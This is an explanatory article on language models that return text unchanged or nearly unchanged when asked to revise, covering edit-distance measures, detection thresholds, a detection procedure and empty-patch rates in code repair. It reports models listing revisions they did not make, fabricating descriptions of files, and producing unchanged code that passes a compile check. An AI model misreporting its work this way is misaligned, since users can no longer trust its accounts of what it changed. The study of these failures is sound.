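# Language models that return their input unchanged when asked to revise

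## What does it mean for a model to return its input when asked to revise?

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to correct grammar, tighten prose, repair code and check answers. Sometimes the model returns the text it was given unchanged, or changes only a comma. This behaviour has no settled name, and users tend to call it "laziness", a label they also apply to several largely unrelated behaviours.

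Suppose someone pastes this paragraph from a parish newsletter into a chatbot and asks for an improved version: "The survey ran from March to May 2024. Over those four months, 212 residents returned the form, and most of them was in favour of the new bus route." "Most of them was" should be "most of them were", and March to May is three months, not four. The chatbot replies "Here is an improved version" and then repeats the paragraph, character for character.

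An undated post on OpenAI's user forum, *ChatGPT fails to correct a sentence that is incorrectly formulated*, describes a similar experience. The user pointed out the mistake and reformulated it, but got the same wrong answer twice, with no visible difference.

### How a model writes a revision

An editor would mark two words of the newsletter paragraph and leave the other twenty-seven alone. Most language models instead write the whole text again from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, with the instruction and the old text as input. Diab (2026), in *Reviser*, trains a conventional rewriter of this kind as a baseline. Such a model leaves a sentence alone by copying it. A good revision of the newsletter paragraph copies twenty-seven words and changes two, while the failed revision copies all twenty-nine.

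Most of the output in any light edit is copied from the input. The documentation for OpenAI's *Predicted Outputs* gives the example of renaming one property in a small JavaScript class, where nearly every line of the answer is known before the model starts. The feature lets a developer submit the current file as a guess at the output, which speeds up generation of the parts that match. Microsoft's *Predicted outputs* presents the same feature as an alternative to having the model "regenerate all the text from scratch". The feature serves GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models, but *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) still describes rewriting the entire code, even for a minor edit, as the predominant method of code editing. A model that rewrites the whole text this way and returns it unchanged generates about as many tokens as it would for a successful light edit.

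In other output formats, leaving the text unchanged is the shortest possible reply. A model can write a diff, which lists only the lines that differ, and software then applies it to the original. Diab's own system starts from the draft and edits it with a cursor, emitting actions (insert a token, move, delete, stop), so it can leave the text unchanged by emitting a single stop.

Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with suitable replies. A model trained this way usually responds to "improve this paragraph" with a paragraph, while a model without this training might continue the text instead.

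Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same draft and instruction should produce the same reply. Hosted models are slightly less consistent than that. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts in ten rounds at temperature 0. Every abstract came back unchanged in at least one round, but the last round changed four of them again.

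The context is the text the model receives as input: the instruction, the draft and any earlier conversation. Ma and Liu (2025) note in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* that models have a fixed context window and no true long-term memory. A model revising a text for the fifth time has no record of the first four revisions unless the prompt includes them.

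### Whose text, and how many times

In the most familiar setting, a model edits text that a user supplies, such as the newsletter or a program that has stopped working. The user's request is itself some evidence that the text needs changing, since people seldom ask for improvements to text that already satisfies them.

Self-correction is different, because the model revises its own answer. Researchers call it intrinsic when the model gets no outside information, such as a test result or a marked answer. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) gives an example from school mathematics. A number *n* leaves remainder 2 on division by 7, and the task is to find the remainder of (*n*+2)(*n*+4)(*n*+6) on division by 7. The model first multiplied 4, 6 and 8 correctly to get 192, but gave the remainder as 1. The follow-up prompt included a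 warning that there might be an error and the instruction "Please correct the error, if any, and rewrite the solution." On its second attempt, the model gave the correct remainder, 3. Because "if any" leaves open whether there is an error, returning the first answer would also be a legitimate response to this instruction, though not to a user who had just pointed out a mistake.

Self-correction studies also tend to check whether the final answer is right rather than whether the text changed. A model can rewrite every sentence of a solution and still reach the same wrong number, so the rate of unchanged answers can't be used as the rate of unchanged texts, or the reverse.

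When a model revises text in a loop, each revision becomes the input for the next. Wu and colleagues write this as *V*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *R*(*V*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is the text after *t* rounds and *R* is the model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings. A text that comes back unchanged is a fixed point of *R*. Reaching a fixed point is expected, since improvement has to stop somewhere, but it is a problem if the text still has faults.

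### What people call laziness

A *no-op output* is a response to a revision request that is identical to the input text. The term comes from programming, where a no-op is an instruction that does nothing. Its counterpart in code repair is the *empty patch*, a response that changes no code. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that had stopped working after an update to an external library, and found that the empty patch was the most common way for a repair to fail. Empty patches were rarely open abstentions and more often resulted from a mistaken conclusion that the old code was still compatible with the new library. An open statement that nothing needs changing is more useful to users than a silent copy, even when the statement is wrong, because they can dispute it.

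A *near-copy* differs from the input by less than a stated threshold, such as 2% or 5% of its characters. Wu and colleagues use 2%, and also require that the word count change by less than 3%. These thresholds measure how much the text changed, but not whether it improved. In the newsletter paragraph, changing "was" to "were" takes three single-character edits in 148 characters, just over 2%. Also changing "four" to "three" brings the total to eight edits, a little over 5%, so a complete repair barely exceeds the looser threshold. Replacing "returned the form" with "sent the form back" would exceed it by more without fixing either error.

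Small edits can also do a lot of harm. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of replacing "often" with "always" in the sentence "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". In a long essay, that edit would fall below any threshold for the amount of text changed, but it makes the claim much stronger.

An *elided output* replaces part of the requested text with a placeholder such as "rest unchanged". This is a common problem in programming, where Cheng and colleagues call it "lazy coding" and note that informal placeholders are too imprecise for automated patching. An elided output may well contain the edit the user wanted but omits the rest of the file, whereas a no-op output returns the whole file unchanged.

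Most writing about lazy models concerns missing or incomplete output. Complaints about ChatGPT spread in November 2023, and Semafor's *Has ChatGPT really gotten lazy?* argued that the model could still do the work but that the usual prompts had stopped producing it. In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo intended to reduce "laziness", meaning cases where the model does not complete a task. Ma and Liu define laziness as premature truncation or partial compliance. In their test, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of whether models keep to a requested length, applies "lazy" to outright refusals and partial attempts. None of these definitions covers a complete text returned unchanged, so figures based on them do not measure how common no-op outputs are.

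A *false claim of change* is a model's statement, given with the returned text, that it made a revision the text does not contain. It can accompany a no-op output or a near-copy. The mildest form is a stock opener. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) includes an editing prompt that forbids the model to begin with "Here is", "Sure", "Revised:" or five similar phrases, which suggests that models readily produce them. If a model uses such an opener whether or not it changed the text, the opener is not evidence of a revision. A list of specific corrections above an unchanged paragraph is more serious, because it gives the reader a reason not to check the text.

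Direct counts of such false lists are scarce, and the evidence that they occur is partly indirect. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) records a session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 described a research project's files. The numerical tables were accurate, but the account also contained three fabrications, including a false description of what one script did. It presented these in the same confident tone as the real results, so the reader had no warning. These were claims about existing files, and claims about edits may well differ, but they show that a current model can misdescribe material it has been working on.

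*Same Change, Different Meaning* examines how a model checks edits. A DeepSeek model acting as judge rejected an edit that only changed "often" to "always". When the same substitution was part of a broader rewrite, the judge wrongly approved the passage, even though its explanation mentioned the substitution and called it a "minor" shift. Comparing the two texts is therefore a better way to find out what a model changed than asking for a summary.

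### A failure or a correct judgement

Models also often change too much when asked to revise, so unchanged outputs don't show a general reluctance to edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini changed the meaning of student essays more than human writers did when revising them, even when it was told to make minimal edits. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) found that models often change more of a function than the task needs, so they trained one small model with a reward for smaller edits. Its edits became smaller, but about a fifth of its outputs then contained no change at all. Zhong and colleagues think the model had become more likely to leave the code alone when it could not work out the edit. Between 19% and 37% of those unchanged functions still compiled, depending on which model had written the original, so a check for compilation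 alone would have counted them as successes.

Those tasks all called for a change, because Zhong and colleagues had run the tests and removed every task in which the existing code already passed all the tests for the new behaviour. Yang and colleagues similarly confirmed that each program failed its tests before any repair, so an empty patch always fails in their benchmark.

Diab tested the opposite case, where returning the input unchanged is correct. The test gives the model an already corrected text with the original instruction and counts how often the model returns it unchanged. These outputs look the same as the failures Yang described, and the experimenter can distinguish them only by knowing whether the input still needed correction.

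When a model is asked to correct its own work, keeping its first answer can be a failure almost as often as it is the right choice. One of the models that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024 answered 55% of mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt and 55% on the second, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model was right to keep its first answer on 55% of the problems and failed to correct its mistake on the other 45%.

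Comparing a model's output with a human revision is of limited help. Diab scored several systems on IteraTeR, a collection of sentences with human edits, using SARI, which compares a revision with both the original and the human version. Copying the input scored 66.7, and no model in the comparison scored higher. Wu and colleagues faced the same problem in their loop, where a text that stops changing may be finished or stuck. They used a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare early and late versions of ten abstracts. It rated the late version higher every time, which is encouraging, but ten judgments from one model are weak evidence.

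An ordinary user has no test suite or reference version to check a revision against, and even the newsletter paragraph is hard to judge. The verb is wrong whatever the facts are, but correcting the dates requires knowing when the survey ran. "March to May" contradicts "four months", and you can't tell from the paragraph which is mistaken. If a model copies the sentence, the contradiction remains. Changing "four" to "three" removes it, but if the survey ran until June, the newsletter now has the wrong end month and a wrong duration that matches it.

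## How is an unchanged or nearly unchanged output detected?

The simplest test is to compare the returned text with the input, character by character. This catches every unchanged output, but only if the program first removes anything the model has added around the text. Suppose the model answers the newsletter request with "Here is an improved version:", a blank line and an exact copy of the 148-character paragraph. The reply is 30 characters longer than the input, so a direct comparison would count it as changed. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by instructing GPT-5.5 to return only the revised abstract. Hess (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a similar instruction in *Analyzing Iterative Code Refinement* when asking it to make Java programs more readable.

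Invisible differences can make an unchanged output look changed. Software may store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and operating systems differ in how they mark the end of a line. Converting both texts to the same form before comparing them removes these differences.

An exact-match test misses near-copies, because a single added comma makes the output differ from the input. Detecting them requires measuring how much the text changed, and most researchers use edit distance.

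### Counting the edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A program finds it by filling in a table of distances between the beginnings of the two texts. Each cell takes the smallest of three values: the cell above plus one (a deletion), the cell to the left plus one (an insertion), or the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus one if the two letters differ and plus nothing if they match. This is the table for "was" and "were":

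| | (nothing) | w | e | r | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **w** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **a** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **s** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right cell holds the answer, 3. One way to make the change in three edits is to replace "a" with "e", replace "s" with "r" and add an "e".

The distance is at least the difference in length between the two texts and at most the length of the longer one. It has no operation for moving text, so swapping two adjacent letters counts as two edits, and moving a paragraph can add up to twice the paragraph's length. A document with the same sentences in a new order may therefore score as a heavy rewrite.

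The distance between input and output can be measured in units other than characters, such as lines. Zhong and colleagues used both characters and lines to compare an original function with its edited version. Counting lines suits their interest in code reviewers, since review tools mark changes line by line. But lines are too coarse for near-copies, because changing one letter counts the same as rewriting the whole line.

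### Dividing by the length

Three edits are a lot in a short sentence and almost nothing in a long report, so researchers divide the distance by the length of the text. They don't all divide by the same length. For texts *A* and *B* with Levenshtein distance *D*, Wu and colleagues use the longer text:

*D* / max(|*A*|, |*B*|, 1)

The 1 only prevents a division by zero when both texts are empty. Kumar and colleagues use the two lengths added together:

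*D* / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

The sentence "The results was significant." has 28 characters, and its correction, "The results were significant.", has 29. The edit distance between them is 3. Dividing by the longer length gives 3/29, or about 0.10, and dividing by the sum of the two lengths gives 3/57, or about 0.05. A light edit barely changes the length, so the sum is about twice the longer length and the result is about half as large. A threshold of 0.05 when dividing by the sum is therefore roughly as permissive as 0.10 when dividing by the longer length.

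Comparing thresholds between papers requires knowing which divisor each paper used, and papers do not always state it. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), a study of models that repeatedly critique their own answers, lists "normalized edit distance" among its methods without giving the divisor. Zhong and colleagues also report a min-max version, which rescales distances to the range found among the systems compared. Adding a system can therefore change the other systems' scores, and a score of zero marks the smallest edit in the group, which may not be an unchanged text.

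The length of the surrounding text matters even more than the divisor. Here is the same correction, "was" to "were", in three settings:

| Setting | Edits | Divided by the longer text | Divided by both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence on its own | 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The newsletter paragraph | 3 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| A 1,500-character abstract | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

If the verb was the abstract's only fault, this revision is perfect, but a detector with a threshold of 0.02 would still class it as a near-copy. Ten corrections of this size would be needed to reach the threshold. As a model gets better at making only the edits a text needs, such a detector will misclassify its revisions as near-copies more often.

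### Published criteria

Most published criteria come from experiments in which a model revises a text in a loop, and are used to decide when the text has stopped changing. Wu and colleagues count a text as a soft fixed point, one that the model changes only trivially, when the edit distance stays within 0.02 and the change in word count within 3% for two consecutive steps. They chose this over requiring identical text because a model may keep adjusting hyphens and punctuation in an otherwise stable text.

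The word-count condition rarely changes the result, but it can when a revision removes many short words. Deleting "the" and the space after it seven times from a 1,500-character abstract takes 28 edits, a distance of 0.019. If the abstract has 220 words, the word count falls by 3.2%, so the step meets the first condition but not the second.

DeVilling instead treats a sequence of revisions as having reached a plateau at the first round where the mean of three successive changes is below 0.05. This rule is considerably more lenient. For example, changes of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 would pass because their mean is 0.047, even though only the last is below 0.02 and the first is a substantial edit.

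Neither rule applies directly to a single request for revision, which has only one step. A study of single requests can use the same thresholds, but without repeated rounds it has no protection against one round with unusually few changes.

In *Revision Matters*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5, now an old model, to revise the code for app screen layouts and then fed its outputs back to it. For each round they reported, without using a threshold, the percentage of outputs identical to the previous version and a similarity score called ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps, and relates its length to the length of the texts. Identical texts score 100. In the example sentence, three of the four words remain in order, so the score is 75.

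Average ROUGE-L, read alongside the share of unchanged outputs, can reveal near-copies that a count of exact copies misses. In the second round, one version of the model returned 64.6% of layouts unchanged at temperature 0, with an average ROUGE-L of 96.2. Raising the temperature to 2 cut the unchanged share to 24.0% and ROUGE-L to 83.1. Since identical outputs score 100, the layouts that did change must have averaged about 89 at the lower temperature and 78 at the higher one. In the first round, when the model worked from the original layout, the average was about 30. Most of the layouts changed in the second round must therefore still have been close to their input, even at temperature 2, so the drop in exact copies overstates the improvement.

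### How much the threshold decides

DeVilling tested the effect of the threshold on 24 sequences in which GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, revised its own answers without outside information. With a threshold of 0.05, nine sequences (38%) reached a plateau, typically at round 5, but with a threshold of 0.02, only four (17%) did, typically at round 8.

The choice of threshold also affects which models appear to have the problem. In rounds 6 and 7, the average change was 0.023 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.071 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.167 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. At a threshold of 0.02, none of these averages counts as stalled; at 0.05, only Claude's does; at 0.10, both Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's do. DeVilling's main result, a 55% fall in the average change, doesn't depend on a threshold. But it shows only that the edits shrank, and many of the texts were still changing.

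Wu and colleagues' results similarly depend on the definition. At the default temperature, all 50 of their abstracts met the soft criterion within ten rounds, 47 came back exactly unchanged at least once, and 28 came back unchanged in the last round. Each of these is a reasonable count of the abstracts that had stopped changing.

Their data also suggest how large an ordinary edit is. At temperature 0, the first revision of an abstract changed 5.9% of its characters on average, with a prompt that told the model to leave good sentences alone and avoid swapping synonyms. A threshold of 0.05 would probably class many of these revisions as near-copies, while 0.02 would class fewer. For light editing of long texts, though, no single cut-off separates good small edits from empty ones. Plotting all the distances, as Kumar and colleagues did, at least lets readers apply their own cut-off.

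### Other measures of similarity

Edit distance weights every character equally, so replacing "big" with "large" counts as a bigger change than replacing "now" with "not". Several other measures are meant to capture how a change affects the content or structure of a text.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, and one minus the cosine is a distance that is 0 for identical texts. A paragraph rewritten in synonyms has a large edit distance but should have a small embedding distance, so measuring both can reveal rewording without new content.

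Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, used embedding distance to stop a loop in which one model wrote an answer and another criticised it. The loop stopped when the distance between successive drafts stayed below 0.06 for two consecutive rounds. In one recorded run, on whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the answer grew from 110 to 162 words between the third and fourth drafts, yet the embedding distance was only 0.007. Adding 52 words makes the edit distance, counted in words, at least 52/162, or 0.32. The extra words may well have been padding, since the quality score slipped from 0.64 to 0.62, but a reader who had asked for a shorter answer would certainly have noticed them.

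Embedding thresholds are hard to set. In Shrivastava's main test, 80% of the 300 distances fell below 0.06, so a single reading below the threshold carried little information and the loop required two in a row. The 2025 study *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* provides reference points for calibration. Researchers had a model edit human-written peer reviews at four strengths and measured their similarity to the originals. The average similarity was 0.984 for minimum edits, 0.926 for moderate ones, 0.862 for extensive ones and 0.680 for maximum ones.

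*AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and revises telescope proposals, treats a revision as insubstantial when its cosine similarity to the previous draft exceeds 0.90. If the two scales were comparable, that rule would dismiss the average "moderate" edit. Embedding models differ, so the scales may not match, and a threshold needs testing with the embedding model it will be used with. The system stops revising early only if the draft's review score has also risen by less than one point.

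N-gram novelty is the share of short word sequences in the new version that appear in no earlier version. DeVilling uses three-word sequences. In the corrected example sentence, both sequences contain "were", so novelty is 100%. In a 220-word abstract, the same correction affects three sequences out of 218, or 1.4%. Novelty is thus as sensitive to text length as edit distance is. Its advantage is that it compares the new text with all earlier versions, so wording that returns from two rounds ago doesn't count as new. It is weak at detecting deletions, because removing an entire sentence creates at most two new sequences, where the neighbouring sentences now meet.

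DeVilling also measured character-level entropy, which depends only on how often each character occurs. It stayed nearly constant throughout, which DeVilling takes as a sign that no information was entering the loop. The simpler explanation is that almost any two English texts of similar length have similar letter frequencies, so entropy is a poor detector of unchanged text.

For code, a program can compare structure by using a parser to turn source code into a syntax tree, a diagram of its declarations, loops, conditions and expressions. Hess reduced each tree to a list of these element types and combined the tree comparison with character and token comparisons. When parsing worked, the tree comparison made up half of the combined score. The combination helps because each part has a different weakness. A harmless reordering greatly lowers the character similarity, a reordering that matters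 may not show up in the token comparison, and a tree reduced to element types contains no names.

These measures diverged widely on Hess's test material. In one set of files, Hess replaced every class, method and variable name with an obscure one. Only 52% of lines still matched the originals, although the programs had the same structure and behavior. It is more dangerous when a measure misses a meaningful change. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a loop may be the whole of a bug fix, but it leaves the list of element types unchanged. Hess therefore also sorted changes by kind, with separate categories for renaming, comments, operators and constant values, among others.

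Summary scores can also hide how much a revision changed. Hess's average similarity covers only modified lines that the program could match to an earlier line. A match requires a similarity of at least 0.6, so the average can't fall below that. After the first round of revision, the average was 0.89, even though only 54% of lines were unchanged.

How edits are spread across a text matters as well as their total amount. *MixDetect* (2026), a framework for finding AI edits in a text, measures the share of words affected and the average strength of the edits to those words, then multiplies the two for an overall figure. Heavy editing of a tenth of the words (0.1 × 0.8) and light editing of most of them (0.8 × 0.1) both come to 0.08, but only the first could satisfy someone who asked a model to rewrite one weak paragraph and leave the rest alone.

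### Blind spots

A model can reword a text heavily without fixing any of its faults. DeVilling read a random tenth of the sequences and found that the models kept changing word choice and sentence structure while the embeddings moved less and less. Accuracy on arithmetic and coding tasks stayed level or fell slightly. A detector based on edit distance would have classified many of those early rewrites as real revisions.

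Where there is an answer key, counting outcomes solves this problem. Kumar and colleagues recorded how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. Before any special training, Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes made large edits on its second attempt at a mathematics problem. It corrected its answers to 4.6% of all problems and spoiled its answers to 15.8%. Its fix rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) was just under 10%, and its break rate (the share of right answers spoiled) was 30%. The two counts are worth keeping separate because they can nearly cancel out. One of the trained models gained only 0.4 percentage points overall, but it had corrected 2.6% of the problems and spoiled 2.2%.

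Prose seldom has a single correct answer to check against, so evaluations usually rely on a judge. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) studied models that rewrote their own standing instructions and checked whether the rewrites were improvements. For each sampled change, a model answered the same question under the old and new instructions, and a judge picked the better answer without knowing which instructions had produced it. The judge saw each pair twice, once in each order, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as no difference. The judge was the same model that had written the instructions, so it may have favoured its own edits, but judging in both orders removes one source of noise.

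Alternation between two versions is harder to spot because each step looks like a real edit. In Hess's schematic example, a model changes version 0 into version 1 and then changes it back, so version 2 is identical to version 0. Comparing each version only with the one before it shows two revisions but misses the repetition.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found this pattern when models paraphrased a text 15 times in a row. In one example GPT-4o-mini moved from "In this way" and "safeguard" to "In this manner" and "protection", and then back again. Their measure compares each text with the one two steps earlier:

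*τ* = 1 − (1/(*M* − 2)) × Σ *d*(*T*<sub>*i*</sub>, *T*<sub>*i*−2</sub>), summed from *i* = 3 to *M*

Here *d* is the normalised edit distance, *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the text at step *i* and *M* is the number of steps. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Repeated polishing, which is closer to ordinary revision than paraphrasing is, scored 0.86. A high *τ* alone is ambiguous, since a text that never changes also scores 1. The text is alternating only if the distance is small across two steps and large across one. These two checks can miss longer cycles, such as the cycle of three that the model settled into when Wang and colleagues also showed it the previous version and asked for something different from both. Hess compared each output with every earlier version, which detects cycles of any length.

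Reformatting causes the opposite error, a large measured change without any revision. Re-indenting a Java file can alter every line without affecting what the program does, and adding headings and bullet points to a memo can push its edit distance past any of these thresholds even though its sentences stay the same. Comparing words or tokens and ignoring spacing removes much of this noise, but a comparison of Python code has to include indentation because it is part of the program.

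Normalised measures are unreliable for very short answers. Adding a full stop to "Paris" gives a distance of 1/6, or 0.17, which is well above every threshold discussed here, so this trivial edit would not be detected as nearly unchanged. Returning "Paris" unchanged for three rounds would be flagged, even though it is the right behaviour if the answer is correct. DeVilling proposes a detector that raises an alarm when both embedding distance and n-gram novelty stay below about 0.05, and acknowledges that it may give false alarms on brief, stable, correct answers. DeVilling expects more than 85% of its alarms to be correct but had not yet tested the detector against hand-labelled examples.

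### A detection procedure

A useful procedure should separately determine how much the text changed and whether the output contains the requested change. The amount of change is easy to compute. Checking for the requested change requires a method suited to the request, such as a test suite for code, an answer key for mathematics, or a search for the new name when the request was to rename something. An open request like "improve this" requires a human reader or a model judge that sees the input and output in both orders. The procedure must also run the same check on the input.

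The version below uses Wu and colleagues' distance and applies their 0.02 threshold only to assign a label, not to judge whether the revision succeeded.

```
check(source, reply, earlier_versions, request):

    text ← reply without its opener, code fences or list of changes
    convert all texts to one form (Unicode, line endings)

    edits    ← Levenshtein(source, text)
    distance ← edits / max(length(source), length(text), 1)

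    if text has a new placeholder such as "rest unchanged":
        amount ← "elided"
    else if edits = 0:         amount ← "no-op"
    else if distance < 0.02:   amount ← "near-copy"
    else:                      amount ← "changed"

    for each version v in earlier_versions:
        if the distance from text to v is below 0.02:
            report "close to earlier version v"

    needed ← source does not yet satisfy the request
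    done   ← text satisfies the request
    harm   ← text loses or alters something it should have kept

    if harm:                   result ← "damaged"
    else if done and needed:   result ← "repaired"
    else if done:              result ← "no repair was needed"
    else if amount is "no-op" or "near-copy":
                               result ← "not revised"
    else:                      result ← "changed, but fault remains"

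    return amount, edits, distance, result
```

The procedure strips the opener "Here is an improved version:" from the newsletter reply, finds no edits, and returns "no-op" and "not revised". If the model corrects only the verb, the distance is 3/149, just above 0.02, and the procedure returns "changed, but fault remains" because the text still gives March to May as four months. For the same verb correction in a 1,500-character abstract with no other faults, it returns "near-copy" and "repaired".

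## How often does a single request for revision come back unchanged?

Published rates range from zero to more than 40%, depending on the model, the task and the prompt. Many are hard to interpret because few studies record whether each input needed a change. The rates for code repair are the clearest, because a program that fails its tests does need a change.

### Broken programs

Yang and colleagues collected 95 software projects that had stopped working after an upgrade to a library, a package of outside code that the project uses. One project moved from version 4 to version 5 of JUnit, a Java testing tool, which required changing the marker `@Before` to `@BeforeEach`. Most of the repairs are large, with the developers' own fixes changing a median of ten files.

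GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote a repair as a diff in a single reply. One prompt contained only the code and the version numbers. A second added the library's raw release notes, and a third, the DepRepair method, replaced those notes with short migration rules. Yang and colleagues also tested two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), which read and edit files over many steps. None of the methods could run the tests while writing the repair.

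| Method | Model | Empty patches | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, no notes | Opus 4.6 | 21 | 27 |
| Direct prompt, raw notes | Opus 4.6 | 32 | 37 |
| Codex, raw notes | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 25 |
| Claude Code, raw notes | Opus 4.6 | 35 | 40 |
| DepRepair's rules | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 |

The pairing of models and counts in this table is partly an inference. Yang and colleagues list the empty patches without naming the model, and they label both agents' runs as having no notes. But an empty patch always fails, so a run can't have more empty patches than failures. Claude Code without notes failed on only 18 projects, too few for 35 empty patches, and Codex without notes failed on only 12. GPT-5.5 failed on 17 projects with the plain direct prompt and 24 with raw notes, so the direct prompts' 21 and 32 empty patches must belong to Opus 4.6.

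On this reading, at least three quarters of the failures in every row were empty patches. The repairs that models did write usually worked.

The headline drop from 32 empty patches to 10 compares two different models. But the number also fell for Opus 4.6 alone. It returned 32 empty patches with the raw notes and at most 17 with DepRepair's rules, since it failed on only 17 projects in total with those rules.

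### Why the models left broken code alone

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the model often wrongly judges the old code to be still compatible. This is plausible because nothing in the project shows otherwise. The old code worked before the upgrade, and no failing test identifies the lines that need editing. In 57 of the 95 projects, the developer's fix used a name from the new library that appeared nowhere in the old code.

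Release notes should help, but they made matters worse. Raw notes mix a few changes that break other people's code with many that don't, such as internal reorganisation and speed improvements. Yang and colleagues argue that the models could not reliably separate the two. DepRepair does this in stages:

1. The model condenses the notes into rules, each giving an old name, its replacement and the edit required.
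2. The system searches the project for the old names and lists the files and lines where they occur.
3. It adds instructions suited to the type of change, such as replacing every occurrence of a renamed item.

A model is unlikely to conclude that there are no incompatible lines when the prompt lists them. But another of the study's results doesn't fit this explanation well. When Opus 4.6 received the rules and the list of lines without the instructions from the third stage, it repaired 58 projects, no more than with raw notes and ten fewer than with no help. If finding the affected lines had been the only obstacle, it should have repaired more. GPT-5.5 did benefit from this prompt, repairing 82 projects instead of 78.

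Yang and colleagues don't report how many empty patches came with a statement that the code was compatible. Some patches may have been empty because the run hit the 300-second time limit.

The difficulty of the upgrade mattered too. In 23 projects, the library had only moved its parts to new locations, and Opus 4.6 repaired all of these with the plain direct prompt. Its 21 empty patches without notes were therefore all among the other 72 projects, a rate of 29%.

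### Other counts from code repair

Empty patches were much less common in another recent test. *Externalizing Requirement-to-Repair Artifacts as Observable Traces for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes a run on 300 repair cases in which 21 patches (7%) were empty. Only 58 cases were solved, so empty patches made up about 9% of the failures. Failures in this test were usually wrong repairs rather than missing ones, as in the library upgrades.

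*Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) reports a much higher figure, but it measures how often patch-selection methods choose unchanged code, not how often models return it. Nafis reanalysed 64,992 outputs that older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had written for 488 Java bugs, and compared methods for choosing one patch per bug. Four of these methods chose the unmodified buggy code for 58% to 63% of the bugs. Some of the methods compared rank patches by their similarity to the buggy code, which favours exact copies.

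The result shows that, for at least 63% of the bugs, the roughly 130 outputs to choose from included at least one unchanged copy of the code. That implies at least 300 copies, or 0.5% of all outputs, though the true share could be far higher. Nafis counted unchanged code as wrong unless there was other evidence about it, because every buggy version in the re-runs had failed its tests.

### Early simplification systems

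For prose, the longest record comes from text simplification, or rewriting a text to make it easier to read. Before general-purpose chatbots, researchers trained separate models for this on pairs of original and simplified sentences. Kriz, Sedoc and colleagues (*Complexity-Weighted Loss and Diverse Reranking for Sentence Simplification*, 2019) observed that these models copied too much of the original because copying is the most common operation in simplification. Their standard model shortened sentences from an average of 23.1 words to 16.1, while human editors cut them to 12.8.

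Those averages don't show how many sentences came back unchanged. *EditNTS* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that count for three collections: WikiLarge and WikiSmall, which are drawn from Wikipedia, and Newsela, which consists of news articles that professional editors rewrote for children.

| Unchanged sentences | WikiLarge | WikiSmall | Newsela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human version | 16% | 3% | 0% |
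| NTS | 43% | 36% | 16% |
| DRESS | 22% | 11% | 12% |
| EditNTS | 11% | 0% | 4% |

NTS is a neural translation model applied to simplification, and DRESS adds a reward for simple, fluent output that keeps the meaning. EditNTS, Dong's own system, explicitly chooses whether to keep or delete each word and where to add new ones.

The human versions are a useful baseline because some sentences are already simple. For at least 28% of WikiLarge sentences, NTS copied the original where the human version changed it. EditNTS left fewer sentences unchanged there than the human version did, so it may have edited some needlessly.

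Some training collections contained many unchanged pairs. In the Wikipedia data for *Simplifying the Bible and Wikipedia Using Statistical Machine Translation* (2017), 30% of sentences were the same in both versions. *Exploring Automatic Text Simplification of German Narrative Documents* (2023) found by hand comparison that its model still copied stories "to a very high degree", but gave no rate.

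### Why a copy can score well

Researchers long scored these systems with BLEU, which measures how much the output overlaps with a human-written reference. BLEU finds the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for its two-, three- and four-word sequences. It multiplies the four shares together, takes the fourth root and lowers the score if the output is too short.

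The newsletter paragraph from the first section has 29 words and two errors, which the reference version corrects to "three" and "were". An unchanged copy shares 27 of 29 words with the reference, 24 of 28 pairs, 21 of 27 triples and 18 of 26 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is 0.81, although it fixes neither error. A revision that corrects both errors but also replaces "returned the form" with "sent the form back" scores 0.83. The scores are so close because the harmless rewording lowers the BLEU score about as much as the two errors do.

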